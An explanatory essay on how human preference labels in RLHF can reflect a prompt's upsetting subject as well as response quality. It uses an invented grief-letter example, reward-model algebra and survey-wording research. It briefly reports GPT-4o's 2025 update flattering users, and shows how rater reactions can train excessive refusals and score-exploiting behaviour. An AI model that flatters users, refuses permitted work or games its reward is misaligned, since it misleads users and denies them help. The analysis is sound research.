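# Whether human preference labels judge an AI model's response or the subject of the prompt

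## What is a rater judging when asked which AI response is better?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model using preference labels, which are human judgments of one or more of the model's responses to a prompt. The prompt is whatever the user wrote, including any scenario it describes. Developers who train on these labels treat them as judgments of the response, but raters also read the prompt, and some prompts provoke strong emotions.

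In an invented case, a woman tells an AI model that a driver killed her brother last spring and asks for help writing to the driver. The model produces two responses. The careful one checks whether a court case is still open, then offers a short, plain draft that says who her brother was and leaves room for whatever she wants to ask of the driver. The careless one offers four stock sentences about loss and healing that could have been written to anybody, then wishes her luck.

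### From a label to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the best-known version, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT with about 40 contractors.

The contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained a language model to imitate them, using roughly 13,000 prompts. For another set of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt from best to worst. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how people would score a response. The reward model is a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. It takes the prompt and the response together as input, and training adjusts it until the response people preferred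 tends to get a higher number than one they ranked lower.

In the last step, the language model wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each response, and a training algorithm adjusted the language model to produce higher-scoring ones. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the version that imitated the contractors, because a model optimized too heavily for an imperfect score can learn to exploit the score's flaws.

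So no person judges the responses used in this last step. The reward model applies what it learned from the labels to prompts that no rater saw. If it learned something odd from raters' marks on the letter to the driver, the same oddity may appear when someone else asks for help writing to a surgeon or an estranged father.

Human raters are useful for judging responses that no program can check, such as a letter to the driver. People can often tell a good letter from a bad one, and Lambert notes that this is much easier than writing a good one. Developers also increasingly train on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics, and AI models now supply many of the labels.

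### Comparing two responses, or scoring one

Preference labels come in two main formats. One is the pairwise comparison, in which a rater picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model, read two candidate responses at each turn, and pick the more helpful and honest one. Anthropic largely let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant. The interface also recorded how strong each preference was, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest as plain wins or losses.

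A preference label means only that the rater judged the chosen response better than the alternative shown. As Lambert points out, both may be wrong, though often this hardly matters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real example in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. The rater preferred a response that named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source over one that named Jacob Zuma. The subject itself seems unlikely to distort anyone's judgment there.

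A single rating scores one response by itself, on a scale such as 1 to 7 or with a thumbs up or down. Without another response for comparison, subtle differences are hard to pick out, as *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) notes. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) points out that a thumbs-up can also mean different things to different evaluators. Users of chat products often give such ratings, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes using ChatGPT's thumbs data as a reward signal in training, on the grounds that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In the case of the woman's letter, a great deal had gone wrong before the model responded, so a thumbs-down might reflect that rather than the quality of the response.

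Many projects collect both individual ratings and comparisons. InstructGPT's contractors rated each response from 1 to 7 and then ranked the whole set. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a large open dataset built at NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had raters score each response from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including correctness, clarity and overall helpfulness, and then say which response was better and by how much. The format matters because two responses to the same prompt share its subject. A rater's reaction to that subject can cancel out in a comparison if it affects both responses equally, but it remains part of an individual rating.

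### Three raters read the same letter

Suppose three raters, Dana, Marcus and Ruth, score both responses from 1 to 7. To see how the subject affects their scores, we can compare them with scores for a duller prompt. The same woman also asks for help writing to her landlord about a broken boiler, and the model again gives one careful response and one made of stock phrases.

| Rater | Driver letter, careful | Driver letter, careless | Landlord letter, careful | Landlord letter, careless |
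|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Marcus | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Ruth | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Dana finds the death upsetting and wants to finish the page quickly. She skims both responses to it and gives each a 2. She also skims both landlord letters, but gives each a 5 because their subject, a boiler, doesn't upset her. The three-point difference is a *topic effect*, the part of a label caused by the subject or scenario of the prompt, regardless of the response.

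Marcus feels sorry for the woman and reads the two responses. He sees that one would help her and the other would not, so he rates them four points apart, just as he does for the landlord. This gap is a *response effect*, the part of a label caused by differences between responses to the same prompt. Developers pay for labels hoping to measure this effect.

Ruth thinks an AI model shouldn't draft a letter like this. She wanted it to decline, perhaps with a kind word and the name of someone to talk to. Neither response does that, so she scores the careless one higher because it at least interferes less. She has no such objection to the landlord prompt, where she prefers the careful draft by four points. Her scores show an *interaction*, which means that the subject of the prompt changes which kind of response a rater favors, or by how much.

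A real labeling form would probably not capture Ruth's view. In a pairwise comparison she can only vote for the careless response, so the reward model trains on an example in which the stock sentences beat the thoughtful draft, with no record that she wanted something other than either response. Wang and colleagues did let raters answer that neither response was valid, but only for pairs too bad to be worth ranking, and they removed any sample in which even one rater chose that option. Their form also had a box for marking a response down for an unwarranted refusal. If the model had declined, a rater who disagreed with Ruth might well have ticked that box.

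Real people mix their criteria more than these three raters do. A more attentive Dana might give the landlord letters 6 and 4 and the driver letters 3 and 1, so her marks would contain both a three-point topic effect and a two-point response effect. Averaging over raters does not separate the two effects either. The careful response beats the careless one by an average of 2.7 points for the landlord, but by only 0.7 for the driver. Somebody who saw only the driver average could easily conclude that the two driver letters were about equally good, but Marcus, the only one of the three who marked them on quality, puts them four points apart.

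### A good response is good for its prompt

Raters need the prompt to judge a response. The careful draft to the driver would be a terrible answer to the question about the boiler. A joke in the last line that might suit a birthday card would be cruel here. How long a response should be also depends on what the user asked for. Under the guidelines that Wang and colleagues used, a response can count as wordy for one prompt while another of the same length counts as brief for a different prompt. Liu and colleagues always write the reward as a function of both the prompt and the response, and it stands for the quality of that response for that prompt.

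Marcus therefore depends on the woman's story as much as Dana does. He knows the stock sentences are bad because he has read about the brother and can see that they leave him out. He also has to guess at missing details, such as whether she wants an apology or only wants the driver to know who died. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors, who had not written the prompts, might misread what a user intended.

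A label is a problem if it would be the same whatever the response did, like Dana's pair of 2s. Those scores may be a sincere record of how she felt, but they contain no information about which letter to write. A label is also worrying if it favors a kind of response because of the subject alone, and Ruth's may be an example. If she recoils from any help that touches on a violent death, the subject determines her answer before she reads either response. But if she is concerned for the woman, for instance because writing to the driver could damage an open court case, her objection looks much more like a judgment of what a good response would be. When such reactions ought to count is a separate question. An interaction is only a pattern in the scores. The preference for jokes in birthday cards but not in letters about a death is also an interaction, and nobody would want to train it away.

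Instructions to raters can reduce the problem somewhat. In conversations with several turns, Wang and colleagues told raters to evaluate only the model's final response, in the context of what came before, even if the conversation opened with nonsense. They also had raters flag and skip certain prompts, including requests for medical, legal or financial advice and requests for unsafe content, whatever the user's intentions. Skipping removes some of the subjects most likely to provoke a reaction, but it also means collecting no human guidance on how to respond to them. Grief isn't on the list, though, so the woman's letter would probably stay in unless a rater took it for a legal question.

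### Why the label cannot settle it

The question is how much of a preference label comes from the response, how much from the subject of the prompt, and how much from the two in combination. It comes before the more familiar questions of whose preferences to collect and how to combine them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that the standard method assumes each person has a preference about the response and that the labeling task captures it. They think this is a fair approximation when one response is clearly better and raters agree on what they are evaluating, but a much weaker one for value-laden or unfamiliar material. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise warns that preference data are not ground truth in the way mathematical labels are, because people produce them under instructions, in a cultural context and often with little time.

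You can't tell from a single label what the rater was judging. Dana and Marcus both gave the careless letter to the driver a 2, but Marcus was criticizing the letter, while Dana would have given any letter a 2. Comparisons have the same problem. If the form forces Dana to choose and she clicks at random, her vote will match Marcus's half the time. Ruth's vote for the careless response looks the same as a vote from someone who likes short answers.

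Asking raters for reasons is of limited help. Wang and colleagues required a sentence or two of justification with every comparison, but Dana could truthfully write that both drafts felt cold without knowing that any draft would have felt cold to her that afternoon. A form can also ask about the prompt separately. For one evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rate the toxicity of the text the model received, the toxicity of what it wrote, and whether the output was more toxic than they would expect given the input. This lets raters record their reaction to the prompt separately, although a rater who is upset by the input may still let that affect the output's score. Telling Dana from Marcus takes more than one label. Researchers need to change the response while keeping the subject the same, or change the subject while keeping the quality of the response the same, and see whether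 the score changes.

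## When can a reaction to the topic change the trained model?

Dana scored both letters to the driver three points lower than the letters about the boiler. Whether that changes the trained model depends on how the developer uses her scores. If training only compares responses to the same prompt, the three points cancel out, and Dana's dislike of the subject does no harm beyond her failure to tell the drafts apart. The three points matter if training compares responses to different prompts, or if her dislike lowers one draft's score more than the other's.

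The algebra is short. Write a rater's score for response y to prompt x as

u(x, y) = a(x) + b(x, y)

Here a(x) is the topic effect, and whatever differs between responses to the same prompt goes into b(x, y), including any interaction. Suppose that raters give these average scores, on a scale of 1 to 7, to a travel question and to the request for a letter:

| Prompt | Careful response | Careless response |
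|---|---|---|
| Travel question | 6 | 5 |
| Letter to the driver | 4 | 3 |

The letter scores two points lower than the travel question whichever response you look at, so a(x) is two points lower for the letter. Raters might be reacting to the death, or the model might write worse letters than travel advice, in which case the letter deserves some of its low marks. The scores don't show which explanation is right, but a(x) cancels either way.

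### Why the topic effect cancels in standard training

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the gap between two scores into the probability that one response beats the other:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(u(x, y₁) − u(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Substituting a(x) + b(x, y) for each score, the gap becomes

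[a(x) + b(x, y₁)] − [a(x) + b(x, y₂)] = b(x, y₁) − b(x, y₂)

and a(x) has gone. The careful response wins with probability 0.73 on both prompts, because 6 − 5 and 4 − 3 are both 1.

The reward model trains on this same difference, so the comparisons contain nothing about a(x) for it to learn. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a way to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It includes a lemma that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by a function of the prompt. A reward model still outputs a number for each response, but the comparisons don't determine the overall level of those numbers for a given prompt. A letter that scores 2.1 therefore isn't necessarily worse than travel advice that scores 3.4.

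Now suppose the developer trains the reward model on single ratings instead, so that it does learn a(x). The topic effect then drops out one step later. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model π to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty of β times its drift from the starting model π₀. (The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to each response.) The best possible model under this objective is

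π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(u(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a(x) to every score multiplies each numerator by exp(a(x)/β). It multiplies Z(x) by the same amount, and the two cancel. Say the starting model writes only these two letters, equally often, and β is 1. The trained model will write the careful one 73% of the time, and it would do the same if the scores were 6 and 5.

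Real training may stop well short of this optimum, but the topic effect a(x) still can't favor one version of the model over another. It adds the same amount to the average reward on a given prompt, whatever the model writes.

The individual training steps are slightly messier. A policy gradient method samples a response and moves the model's parameters in the direction that makes that response likelier, ∇ log π(y|x), by an amount proportional to the reward. Summing over all possible responses, the topic effect contributes this much to the average step:

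Σ π(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x) a(x) = a(x) Σ ∇π(y|x) = a(x) ∇ Σ π(y|x) = a(x) ∇1 = 0

This follows because π times ∇ log π equals ∇π, and probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0. Lambert gives the general rule that subtracting any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves the average step unchanged.

A reaction to the topic that adds the same amount to both responses' scores changes how noisy the training steps are, but not their average. Suppose a model has a single parameter and is equally likely to write a careful letter or a careless one. If the careful letter scores 4 and the careless one scores 3, sampling the first moves the parameter by +2 and sampling the second moves it by −1.5, for an average of +0.25. If the reaction adds 2 to both scores, the moves become +3 and −2.5. The average is still +0.25, but each step is further from it. *Direct Preference Optimization*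 states that such noise can make learning unstable, which is why developers subtract a baseline from the reward.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular way to remove the topic's effect on the reward. The model writes several responses to one prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 4 and 3 become +0.5 and −0.5 after the subtraction, and so do scores of 6 and 5. Subtracting the mean therefore removes the topic effect from every training step, not only on average. As *DeepSeekMath* points out, this suits reward models well, since they usually train on comparisons between responses to the same question. PPO, an older algorithm, instead trains a second network to predict the reward and uses the prediction as the baseline, so how much of the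 topic effect it removes from a given step depends on how good the prediction is.

### One cutoff for every prompt

Developers can also use ratings to choose training data. Suppose a developer trains the model to imitate every response that scored 5 or more. That includes the careless travel advice, which scored 5, but excludes even the careful letter, which scored 4. The model therefore trains on careless travel advice and no letters, even though raters preferred the careful response by the same margin on both prompts.

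The developer can easily remove the topic effect by keeping the best response to each prompt, or by subtracting each prompt's average score before applying the cutoff. But if both letters are bad, these methods can train the model to imitate the less bad one, which a single cutoff is meant to prevent. A single cutoff, however, can't distinguish a low score caused by a poor letter from one caused by an upset rater. Applying the cutoff to a reward model's scores instead of the raters' may not help, because comparisons don't determine the overall level of scores for each prompt.

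### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Users of a chat product who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down are roughly applying a cutoff. They seldom rate two responses to the same prompt, so their reaction to the topic usually can't be removed by subtracting one rating from another.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a method for training directly on labels like these, which are cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons. They named it Kahneman-Tversky Optimization after the psychologists whose prospect theory says that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. For each labeled response, the method calculates

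r = log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

which says how much likelier the response has become since training began. It then compares r with a reference point z₀ to get a value v:

v = σ(k(r − z₀)) if the label is thumbs up

v = σ(k(z₀ − r)) if the label is thumbs down

The constant k sets how quickly the value levels off and is often set to 0.1. With the default weights, the loss for each example is 1 − v, so training makes thumbs-up responses more likely and thumbs-down responses less likely.

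Unlike the group mean in GRPO, the reference point z₀ can't remove the topic effect, because it measures how far the model has drifted, not how raters score the prompt. In principle, z₀ is the average of r over the model's own responses to that prompt. Sampling those responses is slow, so in practice Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate one z₀ for a small batch of different prompts, which could include both a letter and a travel question. They pair each prompt with a response to another one, average r over the mismatched pairs, and replace a negative result with zero. However z₀ is calculated, it affects only how strongly an example changes the model, since the direction of the change depends only on the thumb.

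Suppose scores of 5 or more in the table count as a thumbs-up and lower scores as a thumbs-down. At the start of training, r and z₀ are both 0, so every example has a value of 0.5. Training makes both travel responses more likely and both letters less likely, and it pushes the careful letter down as hard as the careless one. Because probabilities add up to 1, the probability the letters lose must go to responses that nobody rated, so a reaction to the topic can make the model more likely to refuse or change the subject.

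Over a very large sample of the model's own responses, uniform thumbs-downs would average out on the first step, by the same sum that removes a(x) from the policy gradient. But real datasets have only a few responses to each prompt, and training reuses them repeatedly while the model changes.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that adding a function of the prompt, such as a(x), to the reward leaves the preferences and the best possible model unchanged, but changes the distribution of values if the reference point stays fixed. With the reference point at 4.5 on the rating scale and k at 1, the travel responses have values of 0.82 and 0.62 and the letters have values of 0.38 and 0.18, even though the careful response is rated one point above the careless one in each case. The researchers suggest that this result may help explain why KTO's lead over DPO was larger with human judges than with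 automated ones, since comparisons don't capture how satisfied people are. That seems a fair argument for absolute ratings, although the measure of satisfaction also includes how the user feels about the brother's death.

In the KTO paper's experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and on one dataset it still won when the researchers kept only one response per prompt. This doesn't show that topic effects are harmless, because the thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels came from comparisons. The researchers marked the winner of each pair as good and the loser as bad, which canceled any pure topic effect before training began. That cancellation doesn't happen with thumbs from real users. For numerical ratings, the paper suggests using a threshold and giving more weight to extreme scores, which would let the topic effect in and give the most upset raters the most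 influence.

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users to train an April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its early assessment was that several changes, including the use of these ratings, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting this behavior. User feedback can favor agreeable responses, and OpenAI thought it had probably amplified the shift. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

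OpenAI described mostly a response effect, in which users liked being agreed with. It didn't discuss reactions to the subject or explain how it turned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into a reward. If it trained a reward model on those ratings and then compared several responses to each prompt, a pure topic effect would have canceled out in that comparison.

A reaction to the topic could still have affected training in another way. When each prompt has only one rated response, the reward model has to estimate how much of a low rating is due to the prompt. Suppose the model writes soberly about deaths and cheerfully about holidays, and users give more thumbs-downs in conversations about deaths. The reward model could attribute the low ratings to the sober tone. It would then score a cheerful response higher than a sober one on the same prompt, and no subtraction would fix this, because the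 mistake is now part of b(x, y). It is unknown whether anything like this happened with GPT-4o.

### Comparing a letter with travel advice

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that raters should compare responses to different prompts, because this gives better labels and nothing in the theory limits comparisons to a single prompt. Two responses by one model to the same prompt are often about equally good, so raters often pick the wrong one. In their model, a rater picks the better response with probability σ(skill × quality gap), where σ is the sigmoid function. In one worked case the rater gets 67% of pairs right, and quadrupling the variance in quality raises this to 78%. Responses to different prompts differ more in quality on average, so raters should make fewer mistakes when comparing them.

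Their experiments supported this. They used six language models (three, each with and without extra fine-tuning), two datasets and 40,000 labels. They tested how well each reward model could pick the best of many responses to a prompt, and those trained on mixed prompts did better. The advantage was largest when the responses to a single prompt were similar, and it shrank when the researchers deliberately paired responses that differed greatly in quality.

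With the invented scores, the careless travel advice would beat the careful letter with probability 0.73, and travel would win 86% of the time averaged over the four possible pairings of a travel response with a letter. Raters would often agree, but largely about which subject they would rather read about. In their proof, Sun and colleagues treat every difference between prompts as a real difference in quality. Their experiments couldn't have revealed a problem either, because existing reward models stood in for the human raters and also defined the right answers, so whatever level such a model gave to a prompt counted as correct.

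Training on mixed comparisons isn't necessarily harmful. A reward model that learns both a(x) and b(x, y) correctly will still produce the right language model, since a(x) doesn't affect reinforcement learning. The reward model might confuse the two, as in the sober tone example, but enough varied data may well prevent this.

Methods without a separate reward model are more exposed. DPO uses the language model's own probabilities in place of a reward, by rearranging the formula for the best possible model:

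u(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

When two responses share a prompt, the Z(x) terms cancel, so DPO can ignore them. They don't cancel when the prompts differ. A method that still drops them can account for the topic effect only by changing the probabilities of the responses, so whenever travel advice is preferred to the careful letter, training makes the letter less likely. KTO has the same limitation because r has no term for the prompt's overall level.

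### When the model changes the subject

All these cancellations assume that the model doesn't influence the prompt. Lambert's derivation of the policy gradient drops the term for the starting prompt because its distribution doesn't depend on the model. That holds for the first message in a conversation, which usually comes from a fixed dataset, but not for later user messages, which depend partly on how the model responded.

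Suppose the woman asks for help with her letter. The model could start drafting, and the conversation would end with a careful letter that scores 4. Or it could suggest that she plan a trip to take her mind off things, in which case she would agree and the conversation would end with careless travel advice that scores 5. When training credits the first response with the final score, suggesting the trip earns one more point than drafting the letter. The topic effect of the later prompt is now a consequence of the first response, so it belongs in that response's b(x, y) and no longer cancels in the sum over responses.

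Anthropic's crowdworkers compared two candidate responses at each turn. Both candidates followed the same conversation, so a reaction to the topic was less likely to affect the workers' labels. Scores for whole conversations are riskier. A thumbs-down at the end of a conversation might also be risky if a developer uses it as the reward signal for everything the model wrote before it.

### When the reaction falls on one response

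Comparing responses only within one prompt does not remove an interaction between the topic and the type of response. If the example had a third response, a polite refusal, the raters would give it a 5, above the careful letter's 4, because, like Ruth, they would rather the model didn't write this letter. They would give a refusal to the travel question a 1.

The refusal now beats the careful letter with probability 0.73, while on the travel question it beats the careful response less than 1% of the time. Correcting for the topic effect doesn't help, because adding back the two points that both letters lost gives the refusal 7 and the careful letter 6. With β at 1 and the three responses equally likely at the start, the best possible model refuses to write the letter 67% of the time and refuses the travel question 0.5% of the time. If raters feel this way about many sensitive subjects, the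 trained model could refuse too much. A cutoff of 5 would make things worse, since the developer would keep only the refusal for the letter request.

Comparing the average scores would not reveal this topic effect, because the travel question and the letter both average 4 across all three responses.

Ruth has a considered objection, but an interaction can occur without one. Only the careful letter mentions the brother, so a rater who finds the death hard to read about has more to dislike in the better draft. The subject of a prompt usually appears in the responses too, often more in one than in another. When the amount differs, a rater's reaction to the subject is unlikely to affect the responses equally.

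Inattention can also produce an interaction. Suppose half the raters who compare the two letters click at random, as Dana might, while the other half choose the careful one with probability 0.73. The careful letter then wins 62% of the time, and a reward model that fits those votes learns a gap of 0.47 between the letters, compared with a gap of 1 between the travel responses. The order is still right, so a developer who picks the response with the highest score loses nothing in principle. Reinforcement learning, however, weighs the gap against the penalty for drift. With β at 0.25 and both responses equally likely at the start, the best possible model gives the careless response to 2% of travel questions and 13% of requests for the letter. The higher rate for letters comes from the random clicks, not from a preference for careless letters.

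GRPO can undo some of this, because dividing by the standard deviation gives every prompt's scores the same spread. But the division also magnifies small, meaningless differences, and these could be most of the differences on a prompt where the reward model learned very little. Lambert describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that omits the division because dividing favors prompts whose responses all score about the same. The effect of wrong labels also depends on the type of reward model. In simulations where between 5% and 38% of labels were wrong, Sun and colleagues found that the errors harmed Bradley-Terry reward models more than simple classifiers trained to predict whether a response had won. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

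Some evidence of interactions comes from real reward models. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten publicly available reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every possible response of one token (a word or a fragment of one), about 128,000 or 256,000 responses depending on the model. "Love" and "freedom" scored high. In the two models they discuss most closely, words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", scored very low. The researchers think this is probably because these words appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected responses in the training data. If so, ordinary comparisons can give a subject a low score when the responses that mention it tend to lose.

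They then changed the prompt to ask for the best thing ever, and for the worst. When it asked for the best, nine of the ten models responded more strongly to differences among positive words than among negative ones. When it asked for the worst, the pattern reversed on average, though only five of the ten models showed the reversal individually. Many words scored low on both prompts and a few, including "depends", scored high on both, so the scores for "worst" weren't simply the scores for "best" reversed.

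Some of this is just good judgment, since a terrible thing is a good answer to a question about the worst thing ever, and a scrap of computer code is a bad answer to either question. The shift in sensitivity is more interesting because the framing of the prompt changed the gaps between responses, not only their overall level. That change still affects training on a single prompt.

The result is weak evidence about human raters, though. The experiment had none, one-word responses are unlike most of what people judge, and Christian and colleagues found signs that reward models inherit quirks from the language models they start from. The researchers do compare the result to people's known tendency to attend more to an option's good points when asked which one they prefer, and more to its bad points when asked which one to cancel. Labeling forms usually ask which response is better, and the researchers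 suspect this wording makes reward models less sensitive to differences among bad responses, where sensitivity matters most for avoiding harm.

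## What do survey experiments show about how wording and context change what people judge?

Since about 1940, survey researchers have tested how the wording and order of questions affect answers, mostly with *split-ballot experiments*, which give randomly chosen groups different versions of a question. Changing one word or moving one question can shift the results by more than twenty percentage points or have no effect. Researchers disagree about why, and their explanations lead to different predictions about how a rater who has just read an upsetting prompt will score the response.

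### Random halves and one change

To test whether one word in a question matters, a pollster splits the sample at random and asks each half one version, because people who saw both would notice the change and try to be consistent. If the halves are large, they will be similar in age, politics, mood and everything else, including things nobody measured. When their answers differ by more than chance can explain, the wording must be the reason.

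In a small survey, chance alone can produce a large gap between groups. If opinion divides about evenly and the wording makes no difference, the gap between two groups of n people will be at most 1.96 × √(0.5/n) in either direction in 95% of surveys. That is about 6 percentage points for two groups of 500 and 22 for two groups of 40.

Frankovic, in *Forbid Or Allow?*, describes a split ballot that Donald Rugg published in 1941. Half of an American sample was asked "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?", and the other half was asked the same question with "forbid" instead of "allow". 75% of people would not allow the speeches, but only 54% would forbid them, even though not allowing something means forbidding it. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, give Rugg's figures as 62% and 46%. Frankovic's higher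 figures appear to leave out people who had no opinion.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, whose 1981 book reports many experiments on question wording, repeated Rugg's experiment in the 1970s and found the gap again. Klein and colleagues repeated it with 6,344 people across 36 samples and found a larger effect than Rugg did.

The size of the gap between "not allow" and "forbid" depends heavily on the subject, though. In 1989 the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, asked about marriages between black and white people. Frankovic reports that 32% would not allow them and 19% would forbid them. The same survey found almost no gap for a speech by an admitted communist, which 35% would not allow and 34% would forbid. *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (2010), which pools the research since 1940, also reports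 a large average gap with huge variation around it, so Rugg's 21-point gap can't be applied to a new topic.

The General Social Survey also asks one group whether the country spends too little on "welfare" and another whether it spends too little on "assistance to the poor". Far more people want higher spending when the question mentions assistance to the poor. "Welfare" may bring to mind a particular program or kind of recipient, so the two groups may not be judging the same thing. The split ballot shows that the wording caused the difference, but not whether it changed people's opinion of the same policy or changed which policy they had in mind.

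### Asch and the object of judgment

In 1940, the social psychologist Solomon Asch had students rank professions after hearing how other students had supposedly ranked them. Students who heard that their peers admired politicians ranked politicians higher than students who heard that their peers looked down on them. When Asch asked what sort of politician they had been thinking of, the students who had heard the favorable ranking tended to mention national statesmen, while the others had more ordinary party politicians in mind. Asch concluded that the rankings differed more because the two groups were judging different politicians than because their peers had changed their opinion of politicians.

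In a 1936 experiment that Klein and colleagues describe, Irving Lorge and Carl Curtis showed people a statement that "a little rebellion, now and then, is a good thing". More people agreed with it when the researchers credited it to Thomas Jefferson than when they credited it to Lenin. Klein and colleagues got a similar result with George Washington and Osama bin Laden, most strongly in American samples. Asch later argued that readers take "rebellion" to mean some healthy political agitation when the quote comes from Jefferson, but a bloody revolution when it comes from Lenin. If so, it is reasonable to agree with the statement under one name and not the other.

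Question order can also change what people judge. Smith's *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects* reanalyzes an experiment by Schuman and Presser that asked about legal abortion in two cases, when a married woman wants no more children and when the baby is likely to have a serious defect. Asking about the defect first lowered support for abortion in the married woman's case. Support fell by 13 points among people who accept abortion for birth defects (from 69% to 56%) and by 13 points among people who reject it (from 19% to 6%), although the second group was small. The first group's support might have fallen because they had just set aside their best reason for abortion, but this wouldn't explain the drop in the second group.

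Smith suggests that when the question about the married woman comes first, people imagine various reasons she might have, including a birth defect. When it follows a separate question about birth defects, they realize that it covers only women who don't want another child, so they all answer a narrower question. Smith also considers a simpler possibility, that not wanting a child seems a weaker reason right after a very strong one.

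People rely on context most when they don't know what a question is about. In *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988) asked whether people favored the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure bill before Congress. After a block of questions about inflation, 27.5% favored it, compared with 12.5% after neutral questions. Respondents apparently took it for an anti-inflation measure. Many of these answers were probably non-attitudes, given by people with no real view of the bill. When the researchers asked about another unfamiliar issue and explained it in the question, the effect of the preceding questions disappeared.

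The prompt can change what a rater is judging in the same way. The careful letter to the driver includes a plain sentence about who the dead brother was. That sentence reads as a step toward forgiveness if the woman has written that she wants to forgive the driver, and as an accusation if she has written that she wants the driver never to sleep again. A rater who scores the same draft differently in the two cases may be judging both correctly.

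### Why "not allow" is not "forbid"

Asch's argument fits the forbid/allow gap less easily, because both questions concern the same speeches. But Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask* quotes a similar explanation from Rugg, that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent. People who hear "forbid" may judge the ban instead of the speech.

In *Not forbidding isn't allowing* (1986), Hans Hippler and Norbert Schwarz proposed instead that indifferent people say no to both questions because they don't want to ban the speeches or endorse them. Suppose 40% of a population opposes the speeches, 40% supports them and 20% doesn't care. Then 60% will say the country should not allow them, but only 40% will say it should forbid them, although nobody's opinion has changed. Four experiments with 1,008 German adults supported this explanation.

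Another possibility is that the wording affects how people report a view, but not the view itself. *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (Holleman, 1999) tested this with correlations, in experiments on environmental issues and on ethnic groups. Answers to "forbid" and "allow" questions behaved like measures of the same attitude rather than of two different ones. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (Holleman, 2006) reports ten experiments in which the usual explanation, that a yes to either verb sounds extreme and puts off people with moderate views, accounted for only part of the gap. The answers to "allow" questions also had less definite meanings. A person who wouldn't allow something may want a law against it, or may simply not want to endorse it.

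Some evidence suggests that the verb affects people's opinions as well as how they report them. In the three experiments in *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, a total of 655 people read arguments for and against genetically modified organisms, euthanasia or barbecues in public places. Those considering whether to forbid something changed their minds more than those considering whether to allow it. In one experiment, the "forbid" group also rated the arguments on the two sides more evenly. This doesn't refute Holleman, who studied answers to survey questions that came without arguments. But a rater has material to weigh, so the persuasion experiments may be the closer comparison.

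Which explanation is right matters for training, because comparing two responses cancels out the effect of a rater scoring both more harshly, but not the effect of the rater giving different weight to some features.

### Communist reporters and happy marriages

A *context effect* is a change in an answer caused by the questions or items around it. *Lack of replication or generalization* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) describes a classic example from 1948. Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether communist reporters should be free to work in the United States and send home the news, and 37% said yes. In another group, which was first asked whether a communist country such as Russia should admit American reporters, 73% agreed to let the communist reporters in.

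Schuman and Presser argued that the question on its own mostly measures how people feel about communism, but that people who first answer the question about American reporters see that the two cases are alike and apply a rule of fairness. When Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment decades later, about half said yes to the question on its own, and nearly three quarters did after the question about American reporters. The share saying yes to the question on its own had risen since 1948, perhaps because people felt less strongly about communism, while the share saying yes on grounds of fairness had barely changed.

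Fairness can also lower support. Smith found that asking about communist reporters first made people less willing to send American reporters abroad, but only if they had just refused to admit the communist reporters.

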